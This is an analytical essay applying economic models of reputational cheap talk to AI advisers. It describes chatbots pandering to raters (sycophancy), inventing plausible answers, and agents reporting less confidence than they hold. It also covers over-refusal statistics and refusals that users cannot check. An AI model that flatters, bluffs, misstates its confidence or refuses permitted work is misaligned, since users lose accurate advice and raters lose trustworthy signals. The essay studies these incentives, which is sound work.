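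In most cases, the adviser can still give coarse advice credibly. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2005), in *Professional advice*, found that with one tractable type of graded signal, the adviser effectively uses no more than two messages, however rich the language. Their 2002 working paper explains that an adviser can credibly convey the direction of its information but not its intensity. The growth forecaster can say "above 2 per cent" and be believed, because a forecaster with a signal above 2 expects growth above 2 and so wants the evaluator to think its signal was on that side. With some types of signal, even this coarse advice is not credible if the prior is sufficiently lopsided.

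A rational listener takes coarse advice such as "above 2" to mean the average of all the cases in which a forecaster would say it, so their belief is right on average but vaguer than it could have been. To test for withheld information, researchers could predict outcomes from the advice alone, then add the adviser's private information and see whether the predictions improve. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that researchers rarely have access to an expert's private information. They have more access with a language model, because they can often record the probability it gives to each possible answer, although these probabilities are only a rough measure of what the model knows.

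### When the adviser knows how good it is

An experienced adviser has some idea of its own ability, and language models have at least some usable information about their own accuracy. An adviser can't convey its ability just by announcing it, because every adviser would claim to be excellent. But this private knowledge can reverse the direction in which its advice is distorted.

An adviser may understate its case when asked what its evidence shows and overstate it when asked what it thinks. If the evaluator expects the raw signal, the adviser still shades it towards the consensus, though in one worked example abler advisers do so less. If the evaluator expects the adviser's overall belief, the adviser exaggerates. For example, when the consensus is again 2 and the signal is 4, a forecaster whose information is as reliable as the consensus estimates 3, while one whose information is three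 times as reliable estimates 3.5. Estimates far from 2 therefore suggest a good forecaster, so someone whose honest estimate is 3 is tempted to give a higher one.

On yes-or-no questions, advisers who know their own ability can convey information in cases where advisers who don't know it couldn't. The following example uses made-up numbers and the structure in Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment. The prior probability of "on time" is 80 per cent. Half of the advisers have signals that are right 90 per cent of the time, the other half have worthless signals, and each adviser knows which kind they have. If they didn't know, their signals would be right only 70 per cent of the time on average, and they would convey no information. When they do know, the competent advisers report their signals truthfully in equilibrium. The incompetent ones mostly say "on time" but say "late" about 19 per cent of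 the time. If they never said "late", listeners would take anyone who said it to be competent, so the incompetent advisers would all want to say it.

The manager is better off. On hearing "late", they now put the chance of a late delivery at 49 per cent, up from 20. But part of what they hear is feigned knowledge, which contradicts the obvious answer without any evidence and so is easy to mistake for insight.

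The incentive to stand out goes back to Brett Trueman's 1994 model of financial analysts who know their own ability. Advisers with only a vague sense of their ability may not have this incentive. In another of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, competent advisers always receive the same signal, and listeners give the second adviser a 50 per cent chance of being competent. The second adviser copies the first unless its private evidence can raise its own estimate of that chance above about two thirds.

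Gilat Levy's 2004 model also predicts that experts concerned about their careers will too often contradict what everyone already believes, because agreeing does little to demonstrate ability. Hörner and Onuchic group it with a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, in which young managers overreact to new information because bold moves suggest that their information is precise. Older managers underreact, because changing course would suggest that their earlier moves rested on poor information.

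In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers act on their information instead of passing it on, and the evaluator sees each decision but not its outcome. Each decision affects the manager's payoff directly as well as through reputation. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, this is why an observer can work out the manager's information exactly. It may therefore be easier to infer what an AI agent knows if it carries out tasks itself than if it only gives advice, though its decisions may be worse.

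### What the listener already believes

The two-signal model suggests that firms should trust experts more when the outcome is uncertain and less when the firms already have accurate information. Ottaviani gives this rule of thumb in Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*.

Vong (2025), in *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, studies a listener who wants to choose the action that fits the facts and an adviser who wants only to appear informed. Vong finds that the listener relies on prior information alone, however well informed the adviser is, exactly when the listener's prior information is of middling quality. Listeners with very poor or very good prior information do use the advice.

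The March 2026 revision distinguishes informative advice from influential advice. A message that raises the manager's estimate of the chance of a late delivery from 5 to 15 per cent is informative, but it is not influential if the manager would act the same way without it. In Vong's analysis, sufficiently precise prior information helps to restore influence, whereas in the factory example a stronger prior silenced the adviser. Vong allows a much broader class of signals, so the advice to consult experts mainly on uncertain questions is probably less general than it sounds.

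### Choosing between two advisers

Competition between advisers changes little by itself. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an adviser who cares about its standing relative to rivals behaves as it would without them, provided that the advisers' signals are independent and each one's payoff is an average over the evaluator's beliefs. These conditions exclude a contest in which the adviser who looks best takes the whole reward. Hörner and Onuchic study such a contest and reach a much more hopeful result.

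The true answer is a number from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker knows it and the other knows nothing. The judge has an estimate that is within, say, 0.5 of the true answer. If only one speaker's answer is within 0.5 of the estimate, the judge picks that speaker. If both are, the judge has no reason to prefer either.

The ignorant speaker's best answer depends on how the judge breaks these ties. If the judge tosses a coin, the speaker does best with a moderate answer, because the judge finds 0 plausible half the time and 1 only a quarter of the time. The ignorant speaker therefore panders to what the judge is likely to believe.

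Suppose instead that the judge favours the more extreme of two plausible answers by just enough to offset this advantage. The judge then picks the informed speaker about 79 per cent of the time, whatever the ignorant speaker says, and the informed speaker does best by telling the truth. Hörner and Onuchic prove that neither a longer debate nor any rule announced in advance could raise that percentage.

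For chatbots, this means a rater who prefers the less expected of two plausible answers removes the reward for sycophancy, which is telling people what they already believe. Some hallucinations remain, all from the system that lacks the facts. In the basic model, that system mixes its answers so that their overall distribution matches that of true ones, so a user couldn't spot them by how bland or bold they are.

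The model's weak point is its tie-breaking rule. When in doubt, a rater does equally well in that comparison by picking the more extreme answer or the more familiar one, so raters have no incentive in the model to pick the extreme one. If they pick the familiar one, the pandering returns. The model also assumes that exactly one speaker is better informed. Two versions of the same chatbot may both lack the fact in question, and then the rater can only choose between two invented answers.

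Existing reputations also bring back some pandering. Suppose the judge thinks one speaker is three times as likely as the other to be the informed one. If the favored speaker is actually ignorant, it keeps to the middle third of the scale, while an ignorant speaker with the weaker reputation uses the whole scale. We should therefore expect a well-known chatbot to invent safer-sounding answers than an obscure one. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing this by varying which system users think wrote the answers.

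### Which distortion to expect

None of these advisers can say "I don't know" or decline a question for fear of getting it wrong. They can only slant what they say. Backus and Little add "I don't know" as a possible message. The last column of the table is an analogy. Hörner and Onuchic had chatbots in mind, but the other models describe people, so their resemblance to AI advisers shows only where to look for a distortion.

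| Condition | Predicted distortion | AI setting that resembles it (analogy) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser doesn't know its ability, and the prior is strong | Gives the expected answer and hides contrary evidence | The user's question makes clear which answer they expect |
| Another adviser has already spoken | Repeats the earlier answer | A model sees another model's answer before giving its own |
| Evidence comes in degrees | Conveys direction but not strength | A model says "probably" when it could give a percentage |
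| Adviser knows its ability, and the evaluator expects its overall belief | Exaggerates | Raters take a bold verdict as a sign of expertise |
| Adviser knows that it is weak, and the prior is strong | Usually conforms, sometimes contradicts without evidence | A model offers a surprising answer to seem insightful |
| Adviser makes a series of decisions | Overreacts early and changes too little later | An agent on a long task defends its first diagnosis |
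| Judge picks one of two advisers and breaks ties evenly | The uninformed adviser panders | Raters compare two answers and choose at random when unsure |
| Judge picks one of two advisers and leans towards the more extreme plausible answer | The informed adviser tells the truth, and the uninformed one has no reason to pander | Raters prefer the less expected answer when both seem plausible |

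## When concern for reputation produces too much caution

In the cases covered so far, concern for reputation led advisers to bluff, conform or exaggerate. It can also lead them to keep quiet, or to recommend the safe option when their own information favors the risky one.

### The mechanic who stops replacing engines

In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) imagine a mechanic who serves a long line of motorists. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the motorist wants, while a bad one replaces every engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic did but not whether the cars needed them, and any motorist can choose not to hire the mechanic.

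Suppose 1 per cent of mechanics are bad and always replace the engine. The right repair is worth 1 point to the motorist, the wrong one loses 2, and staying away is worth 0. A good mechanic shares these payoffs. If good mechanics are honest, they replace half the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, while a single tune-up proves that the mechanic is good. Hiring is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad mechanic is below two thirds. That chance is 56 per cent after seven replacements in a row and 72 per cent after eight, so motorists stop coming after the eighth.

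Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, all of them necessary, and the eighth customer also needs a new engine. The honest repair earns 1 point but ends the business. A useless tune-up loses 2 points but proves that the mechanic isn't bad. If future business is worth more than 3 points, the good mechanic does the tune-up.

The eighth motorist can work out that, whatever the car needs, a good mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine. Either is right only half the time, so the motorist stays away, however likely the mechanic is to be good. Seven replacements are therefore enough to end the business, so a mechanic who has replaced six engines has the same reason not to replace the next one. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, an MIT lecture, proves that a sufficiently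 patient mechanic never gets any work, provided that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that condition, the mechanic may get occasional work, but the average payoff still falls towards zero as patience grows.

The chance that an honest mechanic's first eight cars all need new engines is only 1 in 256, yet that possibility is enough to put him out of business. If motorists couldn't see a mechanic's record, good mechanics would repair honestly and every motorist would hire. Real motorists probably don't reason back through eight steps, so I think total collapse is the extreme case and the needless tune-up on the eighth car is more realistic.

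In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) find that the main conditions for this result are that customers can stay away and that anything the adviser could do to deserve their custom will sometimes look like the work of a bad adviser. Letting later motorists see whether the car ran afterwards doesn't keep motorists hiring unless that evidence is perfectly accurate. It does help if enough mechanics are honest out of habit, with no thought for their reputation. With the payoffs above, motorists always hire if more than a third of mechanics are honest in this way. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. For example, a taxi firm with many cars to repair has more reason than a passing motorist to find out whether a mechanic is any good.

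For an AI adviser, the equivalent of replacing the engine might be fully rewriting a faulty program. If bad coding agents are notorious for rewriting everything, a good one may patch code that needs a rewrite. The analogy is loose, because most users never see what an agent recommended to other people. Published reviews of the agent are the closest equivalent to the mechanic's record.

### A true report that sounds biased

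In the mechanic's case, concern for reputation distorts an action. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) finds a similar distortion when the adviser only gives advice. Its example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Racists also oppose affirmative action, so saying this would make the policy maker trust the scientist less on other questions. The scientist may therefore recommend a policy they think is wrong.

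A stockbroker makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A share is equally likely to rise or fall, and every broker has evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time. Half of all brokers want what the investor wants. The other half have shares to unload and always say "buy". If good brokers report their evidence truthfully, the investor's belief that this broker is good starts at 50 per cent and then moves as follows:

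- After "don't buy", it rises to 100 per cent, because only good brokers say that.
- After "buy" and a rise in the share, it falls to 44 per cent.
- After "buy" and a fall in the share, it falls to 17 per cent.

So even correct advice to buy damages the broker's reputation. The advisers in the previous section wanted to seem able, so they always gained from being right. Here the investor doubts the broker's motives, and correct advice doesn't rule out bias because biased brokers are also right half the time.

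Morris's good adviser wants a good reputation only so that people will listen to later advice. In the last round, when brokers no longer have a reason to protect their reputations, "buy" from a fully trusted broker raises the investor's estimated chance of a price rise from 50 to 80 per cent. The same advice from a broker with a 50 per cent reputation raises it only to 60. A public-spirited broker may therefore give bad advice now to protect a reputation that will help investors make better decisions later.

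If the later decisions matter enough, the first round of advice conveys no information. The more often good brokers say "don't buy", the more suspicious "buy" becomes, until biased brokers stop saying it too. Everyone then gives the same advice, so the good brokers fail to distinguish themselves from the biased ones. An earlier draft, Morris (1997), adds that when today's decision is important enough, there is an equilibrium in which the good adviser tells the truth. We should therefore expect this kind of caution more on minor questions asked early in a long relationship than on a single high-stakes question.

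The draft also shows that a good adviser's incentive to lie depends on which kind of bad adviser the listener fears. If bad advisers are honest but ill informed, a good one has a reason to lie only when the truth is very surprising. If bad advisers want the opposite of whatever the listener wants, a good one gains by telling the truth. Advisers can also feign bluntness. Chen and Ishida (2014) describe circumstances in which unbiased experts take a "politically incorrect" position for the sake of their reputation.

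Listeners still have reason to consider an adviser's record. Morris points out that concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps listeners identify them, and that either benefit can outweigh the information lost to caution. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, finds that advisers who want to seem unbiased may withhold even facts that the listener could have verified. Committing to a disclosure policy in advance prevents this loss if advisers care enough about seeming unbiased.

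A chatbot might face Morris's problem when a user asks whether to buy its developer's product or a rival's. If the developer's product is better, a biased chatbot would recommend it too, so a chatbot trained to win users' trust could learn to recommend the rival's. The same logic can affect how much confidence a chatbot reports, and Arghal and colleagues' model includes AI agents that report less confidence than they have.

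### Why trusted advisers play safe

A good reputation for ability can make an adviser cautious, even if nobody doubts its motives. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, study an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one, such as an established treatment or a new procedure. The safe option reveals nothing about the expert, so their reputation doesn't change. If the client follows a risky recommendation, everyone sees whether it worked.

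The expert recommends the risk only when its probability of success is above a cutoff. If the expert cares only about reputation, the cutoff is

loss from a failure / (gain from a success + loss from a failure).

This is the earlier threshold for guessing on a test, except that L is now the reputational loss from a failure divided by the gain from a success.

Bayes' rule suggests why the cutoff might rise with reputation. Suppose competent experts succeed with 80 per cent of their risky recommendations and incompetent ones with 50 per cent. For simplicity, these rates stay fixed here, although they would change with the cutoff in the full model. Each percentage point of reputation is also assumed to be worth the same to the expert.

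| Reputation before (%) | After a success (%) | After a failure (%) | Confidence needed to recommend the risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 4 | 53 |
| 50 | 62 | 29 | 65 |
| 90 | 94 | 78 | 77 |

People already expect the expert with a 90 per cent reputation to succeed, so another success adds less than 4 points to that reputation, while a failure removes almost 12. This expert therefore does not recommend a procedure with a 70 per cent chance of working, although the expert with a 10 per cent reputation would.

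Lukyanov and Vlasova's key assumption is that as an expert's reputation rises, failures become more damaging relative to the benefit of success. Their appendix gives counterexamples in which this assumption fails and the relationship between reputation and risk can reverse. They also suggest that trusted experts are more cautious because clients follow their risky advice more often. I don't find this convincing for the one-shot model, because being followed more often increases the gain and the loss by the same proportion and so cancels out of their formula.

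The repeated version, Lukyanov and Vlasova's *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (2025), gives a better reason for caution. The people who carry out the advice work harder when they trust the adviser, so if they fail, the adviser can't blame their lack of effort and the advice itself looks worse. This makes a trusted adviser more cautious, especially one who values the future more.

Both versions predict that senior advisers will recommend risks less often than junior ones but succeed more often when they do. Seeing this pattern wouldn't prove that reputation caused it, because senior advisers may know more about which risks to avoid.

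### Advice that leaves nothing to check

In these models, safe advice protects an adviser's reputation because it produces no evidence of whether the advice was right. Camara and Dupuis (2019) build their theory on this idea in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*. If an analyst advises against funding a start-up and investors listen, nobody finds out whether it would have made money. Similarly, a referee who recommends rejecting a paper can keep it obscure, so the recommendation goes unquestioned.

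In the previous section's factory example, the manager always learned whether the delivery was late. So with a prior of 60 per cent for "on time", an adviser who received a "late" signal did best by reporting it.

With the same numbers, the question could instead be whether a start-up will succeed, with a prior of 60 per cent for failure. The adviser receives a signal of success, which raises the chance of success to two thirds. If the adviser says "invest", the result becomes public and their expected reputation is 0.44, as before. If they say "don't invest", nobody invests and there is no result to observe. An investor who trusts the adviser then judges them only by how well the advice fits the prior, which gives a reputation of 0.55. So the adviser recommends against a start-up that they think will probably succeed. If the result were visible either way, "don't invest" would give them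 an expected reputation of only 0.22.

Camara and Dupuis conclude that concern for reputation makes it harder for unknown products to enter a market, because experts confirm the public's low expectations. They also find a "Guru Effect", in which a better reputation can make an adviser less believable. When a famous critic pans a film, audiences stay away and don't find out whether the review was right. An unknown critic can't keep audiences away, so word of mouth will expose a dishonest review, which keeps the critic honest. Competing advisers and customer reviews weaken the effect by providing evidence that no single adviser controls.

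In *Reputation without a Control Group*, Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026) consider an adviser who warns that a project is hard. A team that trusts the warning uses extra resources and succeeds, but its success doesn't show whether the extra resources were necessary. In the equilibrium they construct, the adviser lets one team test the warning by using the standard method. If that improves the adviser's reputation, the adviser withholds the next project, so that the know-how needed to use the standard method cheaply dies out. The following team then pays for the resource-intensive method, and the warning goes largely untested. Lashkery and Lukyanov use a numerical example to prove that this can happen, but don't claim it is common.

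Some AI refusals also can't be checked. If an assistant says nobody could recover a damaged file and the user deletes it, the user never learns whether the assistant was wrong. But a user who puts the same request to another assistant may find out in seconds.

### Simple advice and pretended ignorance

An adviser can also avoid judgement by leaving out detail. In Davies (2022), *Why do experts give simple advice?*, an expert can say "take the treatment" or "take the treatment only if you have this symptom". Only a competent expert names a symptom that predicts whether the treatment works. Simple advice is right half the time whoever gives it, so people learn nothing about the expert from it.

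Suppose the expert has a reputation of 50 per cent, and conditional advice is right 90 per cent of the time from a competent expert and 50 per cent from an incompetent one. On average it is then right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for simple advice. Being right would raise the expert's reputation to 64 per cent, and being wrong would lower it to 17. The expert's reputation would still be 50 per cent on average, so conditional advice threatens only an expert for whom the risk of the fall outweighs the chance of the rise.

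A client who rehires the expert only if their reputation is at least 50 per cent creates this problem. Simple advice guarantees the next contract, while conditional advice carries a 30 per cent risk of losing it. If the contract is worth more than two thirds as much to the expert as a correct decision by the client, the expert gives simple advice. But if the client requires a reputation of at least 60 per cent, simple advice guarantees dismissal, so the expert has every reason to give conditional advice. An expert whose reputation is just below the client's threshold will therefore take a risk that one just above it would avoid.

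Experts in Davies's main model don't know whether they are competent, so his description of competent experts as pretending to be ignorant is a little misleading. When he lets them know, in the version with a rehiring threshold equal to the expert's current reputation, incompetent experts copy whatever competent ones do. Either everyone gives conditional advice or, when the contract is valuable enough, no equilibrium exists (leaving aside a knife-edge case). So the model explains why an adviser unsure of its ability might withhold useful detail, but it is weak evidence that advisers who know they are competent will pretend to be ignorant.

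### Silence or a bluff?

These findings seem to contradict the first section, where admitting ignorance hurt an adviser's reputation and advisers bluffed. They differ partly because of what people infer from safe advice. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that it leaves the expert's reputation unchanged. Davies's simple advice has the same effect because experts who don't know their own ability can't reveal it through their choice of advice. If listeners think that only weak advisers give safe advice, caution no longer protects an adviser's reputation.

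It also matters whether abstaining hides the outcome. On a benchmark it doesn't, because the examiner has the answer key and can count every abstention. An investor who stays out of a start-up has no answer key, so an adviser can hide ignorance better by saying "don't invest" than by saying "I don't know" on a factual test.

When outcomes are visible, whether an assistant guesses or stays silent depends on the relative size of the rewards. Grading on accuracy alone encourages guessing. A hospital encourages silence if it ignores an assistant's thousand good answers but withdraws the assistant after one dangerous answer.

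Concern for reputation can make good advisers too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on what bad advisers are known for. If bad mechanics replace every engine, a good mechanic replaces too few, but if lazy mechanics did only tune-ups, good mechanics would, by the same argument, replace engines that worked. Users who mainly associate bad chatbots with made-up facts will think better of one that abstains, while users tired of needless refusals may think better of one that answers anything.

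### Which way have AI developers moved?

Early chatbots sometimes refused harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built a test called XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original safety instructions, refused 38 per cent of them outright. It refused fewer without those instructions, so at least some of the refusals came from the developer's choice of instructions, not from an inability to understand the questions. The questions were deliberately tricky, so the figure doesn't measure how often Llama 2 refused ordinary users.

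AI models now give far fewer medical disclaimers, a clear move away from visible caution. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 models to 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models on the questions, and from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025 on the images.

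Disclaimers may have declined partly because developers discovered that confident answers win customers, but there are other explanations. Models became more accurate, and for images the more accurate ones tended to include fewer disclaimers. Raters may dislike reading the same warning every time, and a company can move the warning from the answer to its terms of use. The measure was also narrow, counting only answers that acknowledged that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. Just telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

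A stock disclaimer is also a poor guide to what an adviser knows. If a model attaches the same disclaimer to an answer it is 99 per cent sure of and to one it has made up, users may be reminded to be careful, but they can't tell from it which answer to doubt. A fall in abstentions on questions the model can't answer would therefore be better evidence about its honesty than the loss of the disclaimer.

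Developers have moved in different directions on that measure. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than its predecessor, whereas Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. Concern for reputation may not explain either change, since training for calibration can by itself make a model abstain too often. A count of refusals or disclaimers isn't enough to tell whether a particular model has become too cautious, because it doesn't show how often the model could have correctly answered the questions it declined.

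## What must be checked before "I don't know" is safe to say

An adviser does nothing wrong by declining a question nobody could have answered, but it has probably failed if it declines an easy one. Backus and Little's theory of admitted ignorance is based on this difference. They find that checking whether the question could have been answered often gets experts to admit ignorance. Checking whether their answers are right, the obvious way to discourage bluffing, doesn't do this by itself.

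### Good experts and bad experts without an answer

In their running example, the head of an environmental agency, here called the regulator, asks a scientist whether a chemical harms people. As in the first section's example, good experts know the answer if anyone could, and bad experts know nothing. Only good experts can tell when the research doesn't settle the question. Experts know which kind they are.

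An expert without an answer is therefore either a bad expert or a good expert facing an unanswerable question. Neither can tell whether the chemical is harmful, and the good expert's only advantage is knowing that the question is unanswerable.

A question is "unanswerable" when the available evidence doesn't settle it, even if the truth may come out later. In the 2018 working paper, Backus and Little give the examples of a consultant who has to estimate demand from data that can't reveal it, and a pundit who has to call a close election.

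After hearing the expert, the regulator chooses how strictly to regulate, from 0 (right for a harmless chemical) to 1 (right for a harmful one). The decision's score is 1 minus the squared distance from the right level, so the regulator does best by matching strictness to the probability of harm. An honest "I don't know" is useful because it leads to moderate regulation. The regulator may then learn more before revising the expert's reputation for ability.

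Suppose 60 per cent of experts are good, 40 per cent of questions are answerable, and the chemical has a 60 per cent chance of being harmful. Honest experts would give a definite answer 24 per cent of the time, and those answers would always be right. The regulator's decisions would score 0.818 on average, compared with 0.76 without advice.

### What each check does

With no validation, the regulator learns nothing more, and bluffing pays, as in the first section's example. If experts are honest, a definite answer earns a reputation of 1, but "I don't know" earns only

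(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4) ≈ 0.47.

Backus and Little find that if experts care only about their reputations, their messages convey nothing, because even an expert who knows the answer gains nothing by reporting it. If experts also care even slightly about the decision, those who know the answer report it, but the others still guess.

With state validation, the regulator later learns whether the chemical was harmful. This seems to make guessing dangerous, but a wrong guess shows only that the expert didn't know, and good experts often don't know either. At worst, the expert's reputation falls to 0.47, exactly where admitting ignorance would have left it. If the regulator expects honesty, an uninformed expert who says "harmful" can therefore expect at least

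0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.47 ≈ 0.79.

So nobody admits ignorance. In equilibrium, uninformed experts say "harmful" 66 per cent of the time and "harmless" the rest. This guessing makes a correct answer less impressive, and a correct "harmful" now earns a reputation of only 0.64. Guessing still earns about 0.58 on average, more than the 0.47 for admitting ignorance.

The check improves decisions, but only by about a quarter as much as honest advice would. Hearing "harmful" raises the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm from 60 to 69 per cent, and decisions score 0.775.

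The result changes if the regulator also learns whether the research could have settled the question. If the question was unanswerable, saying "I don't know" leaves the expert's reputation at 0.6, because no expert could have answered it. If the question was answerable, saying "I don't know" reduces the expert's reputation to 0, because a good expert would have found the answer. A definite answer gives the expert a reputation of 1 if the question was answerable and the answer was right, and 0 otherwise.

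A bad expert can't tell which kind of question this is. Honesty pays off if the question was unanswerable, and a guess of "harmful" pays off if the question was answerable and the chemical is in fact harmful:

- honesty: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- guessing: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

A good expert without an answer has an easier choice. They know the check will vindicate them, so honesty earns 0.6 and any guess earns 0. With both checks, everyone can be honest in equilibrium.

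With difficulty validation alone, the regulator learns whether the question was answerable but not the answer. This does nearly as well if experts care slightly about the decision, because that concern is enough to make informed experts tell the truth. Without it, an expert who knows that the chemical is harmful has no reason to say so rather than call it safe, since the regulator never checks the answer. But a bad expert who guesses no longer has to guess right, so guessing is now worth 0.40 if everyone else is honest, slightly more than the 0.36 for honesty.

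Full honesty is then an equilibrium only if the share of answerable questions is no higher than

p / (1 + p),

where p is the share of good experts. With p at 0.6, the limit is 0.375. (One equation in the 2018 working paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its Proposition 8 and the published article both have it right.) The example's 40 per cent is just over the limit, so bad experts bluff a little. They admit ignorance 90 per cent of the time and guess the other 10 per cent. Their occasional bluffs make definite answers slightly less impressive, until guessing and honesty are both worth 0.375 to them.

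### When most questions have answers

If 70 per cent of questions are answerable, full honesty fails even with both checks, because guessing is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to a bad expert and honesty only 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Good experts still admit ignorance when they have no answer. According to the payoff formulas in the *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (2020), bad experts admit it only 15 per cent of the time and say "harmful" 81 per cent of the time.

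When difficulty validation checks whether a question was answerable, and experts care slightly about the decision, bad experts never say "I don't know", so anyone who says it must be good. A regulator who understood this would think more highly of an expert for saying it. Bad experts still wouldn't copy it, because there is a 70 per cent chance that the check would show the question to be answerable, and their admission would then reveal that they are bad.

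Experts who care enough about the decision will be honest under any check. The table gives the weight they must put on the decision to be fully honest. A weight of 2 means that an expert values turning the worst possible decision into the best twice as much as raising their reputation from 0 to 1.

| What the regulator learns afterwards | Weight needed if 40% of questions are answerable | Weight needed if 70% are answerable |
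|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| The true answer | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Whether the question was answerable | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Both | 0 | 1.5 |

Difficulty validation is much better than state validation when most questions are unanswerable, but worse for full honesty when most are answerable. It can even be worse than no validation. If 90 per cent of experts are good and 75 per cent of questions are answerable, the weight needed for full honesty is 3.3 with difficulty validation and 1.9 with no validation. When so many experts are good, people forgive an unexplained "I don't know" because they assume that the question was hard. They can't assume this when difficulty validation shows that the question was easy.

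More answerable questions can also lead to worse decisions. With difficulty validation and slight concern for the decision, the regulator's average score is 0.814 when 37.5 per cent of questions are answerable and everyone is honest. It falls to 0.803 at 55 per cent and recovers only to 0.812 at 70 per cent. Good experts know more answers, but bad experts guess more often, and the regulator can't tell the two apart when it hears an answer.

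The theory is therefore most encouraging about research frontiers, where good experts often have no answer, and less so about routine work. Backus and Little suggest several ways to find out whether a question was answerable. An organisation can ask other experts to review the evidence, have someone who understands research methods judge the advice, or ask some experts only whether the evidence is solid. It can also pay a flat fee to an expert it probably won't hire again, who then has less reputation to protect.

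### The belief behind the negative result

The case against state validation depends on what a regulator should conclude from a wrong answer when experts are expected to be honest. In an honest equilibrium, nobody gives a wrong answer, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the regulator should believe after seeing one. The usual definition of equilibrium then allows any belief, including that only a bad expert would have guessed.

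Backus and Little rule that belief out with a stricter definition, Markov sequential equilibrium, which requires experts with identical incentives to behave identically and the regulator to interpret unexpected behaviour on that basis. Under state validation, a bad expert and a good expert facing an unanswerable question have identical incentives, because both put the chance of harm at 60 per cent and both face the same check. The regulator can't treat a wrong guess as more typical of one than of the other, so the reputation after a wrong guess can't fall below 0.47. This limit doesn't hold under difficulty validation, because the good expert knows what the check will reveal and the bad one doesn't.

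Without the restriction, the regulator could give an expert who guesses wrong a reputation of 0. Guessing "harmful" would then be worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which is still more than 0.47, so honesty fails in this example either way. In other cases, state validation can support honesty whenever the reputation for admitting ignorance is at least as high as the probability of the likelier answer. With 60 per cent good experts and two equally likely answers, this requires that at most a third of questions be answerable.

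Backus and Little compare the harsh belief to an empty threat and point out that it is fragile. If experts had a tiny, random dislike of lying, unrelated to their ability, good and bad experts without an answer would guess equally often, and a wrong guess would be no evidence of which kind had made it. But they concede that a tiny difference in the incentives of good and bad experts could bring back many of the excluded equilibria. They call this a red herring because, they argue, a theorist should state such differences openly.

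When judging a real adviser, a wrong answer is evidence of weakness if weak advisers bluff more often than strong ones who happen to lack an answer. Checking answers (state validation) then works better than the theorem implies. Weaker language models may well bluff more often, since they may also be worse at detecting when they lack an answer. It is therefore safer to conclude that a wrong answer damages an adviser's reputation less than one might expect when good advisers often lack answers too than that state validation never works.

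Difficulty validation requires some questions that no expert can answer. If the "unanswerable" questions were only very hard, an outstanding expert might answer one, so the regulator couldn't treat a definite answer as a bluff. In their supplement, Backus and Little also let expert ability and question difficulty vary continuously. In that case, if the likelier answer has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, honesty requires about 29 per cent of questions to be impossible for everyone, even with both checks.

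### Can listeners recognise an unanswerable question?

The theory assumes that evaluators find out whether a question was answerable. Sometimes they can judge this themselves, and psychologists have tested whether they use that judgment. *The better part of not knowing* (Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil, 2015) coined the term "virtuous ignorance" for admitting that something can't be known.

In their first experiment, two people who both claimed to be experts answered the same question. One gave an exact number. The other said, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." For each of 16 questions, participants chose the better expert. Half of the questions were knowable (how many keys a piano has) and half were not (how many leaves there are in Yellowstone National Park). The participants were 53 adults and a little over 100 children, mostly aged 5 to 10.

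People of all ages mostly chose the expert who gave an exact number when the question was knowable. When it was unknowable, adults chose the expert who admitted ignorance 90 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for children in grades four to six, 47 per cent for those in grades two and three, and 27 to 28 per cent for the two youngest groups.

The second experiment tested whether younger children choose confident experts because they don't realise that some facts, such as the number of leaves in Yellowstone, can't be known. It asked 55 children aged 5 to 8 and 40 adults to rate how hard it would be to find out various facts, on a scale from 1 to 900, and then to choose between experts. Even the 5- and 6-year-olds rated unknowable facts as harder, at 557 on average compared with 371 for knowable ones, but they chose the expert who admitted ignorance only 24 per cent of the time,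 compared with 83 per cent for adults. When Kominsky and colleagues used both age and difficulty ratings to predict the choices, only age mattered. Recognising that a question is unanswerable doesn't guarantee that a listener will mark down a confident answer to it. The journal version, also called *The better part of not knowing* (2016), adds an experiment with predictions about the future and finds the same pattern.

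People judge smart speakers in a similar way. Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues (2025), in *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, showed pairs of smart speakers to 124 children and 115 of their parents. From about age 8, children usually preferred the speaker that said it didn't know the answer to questions about the future. For questions about things impossible to count, they didn't do so consistently until about 10. Adults treated the two kinds of question alike. Children familiar with smart speakers were more willing to accept exact answers to unanswerable questions, particularly at older ages. The researchers suggest that these children may have used the devices as calculators or for homework and so expect more of them. The families were all American and mostly well off, so other children may expect different things from a speaker.

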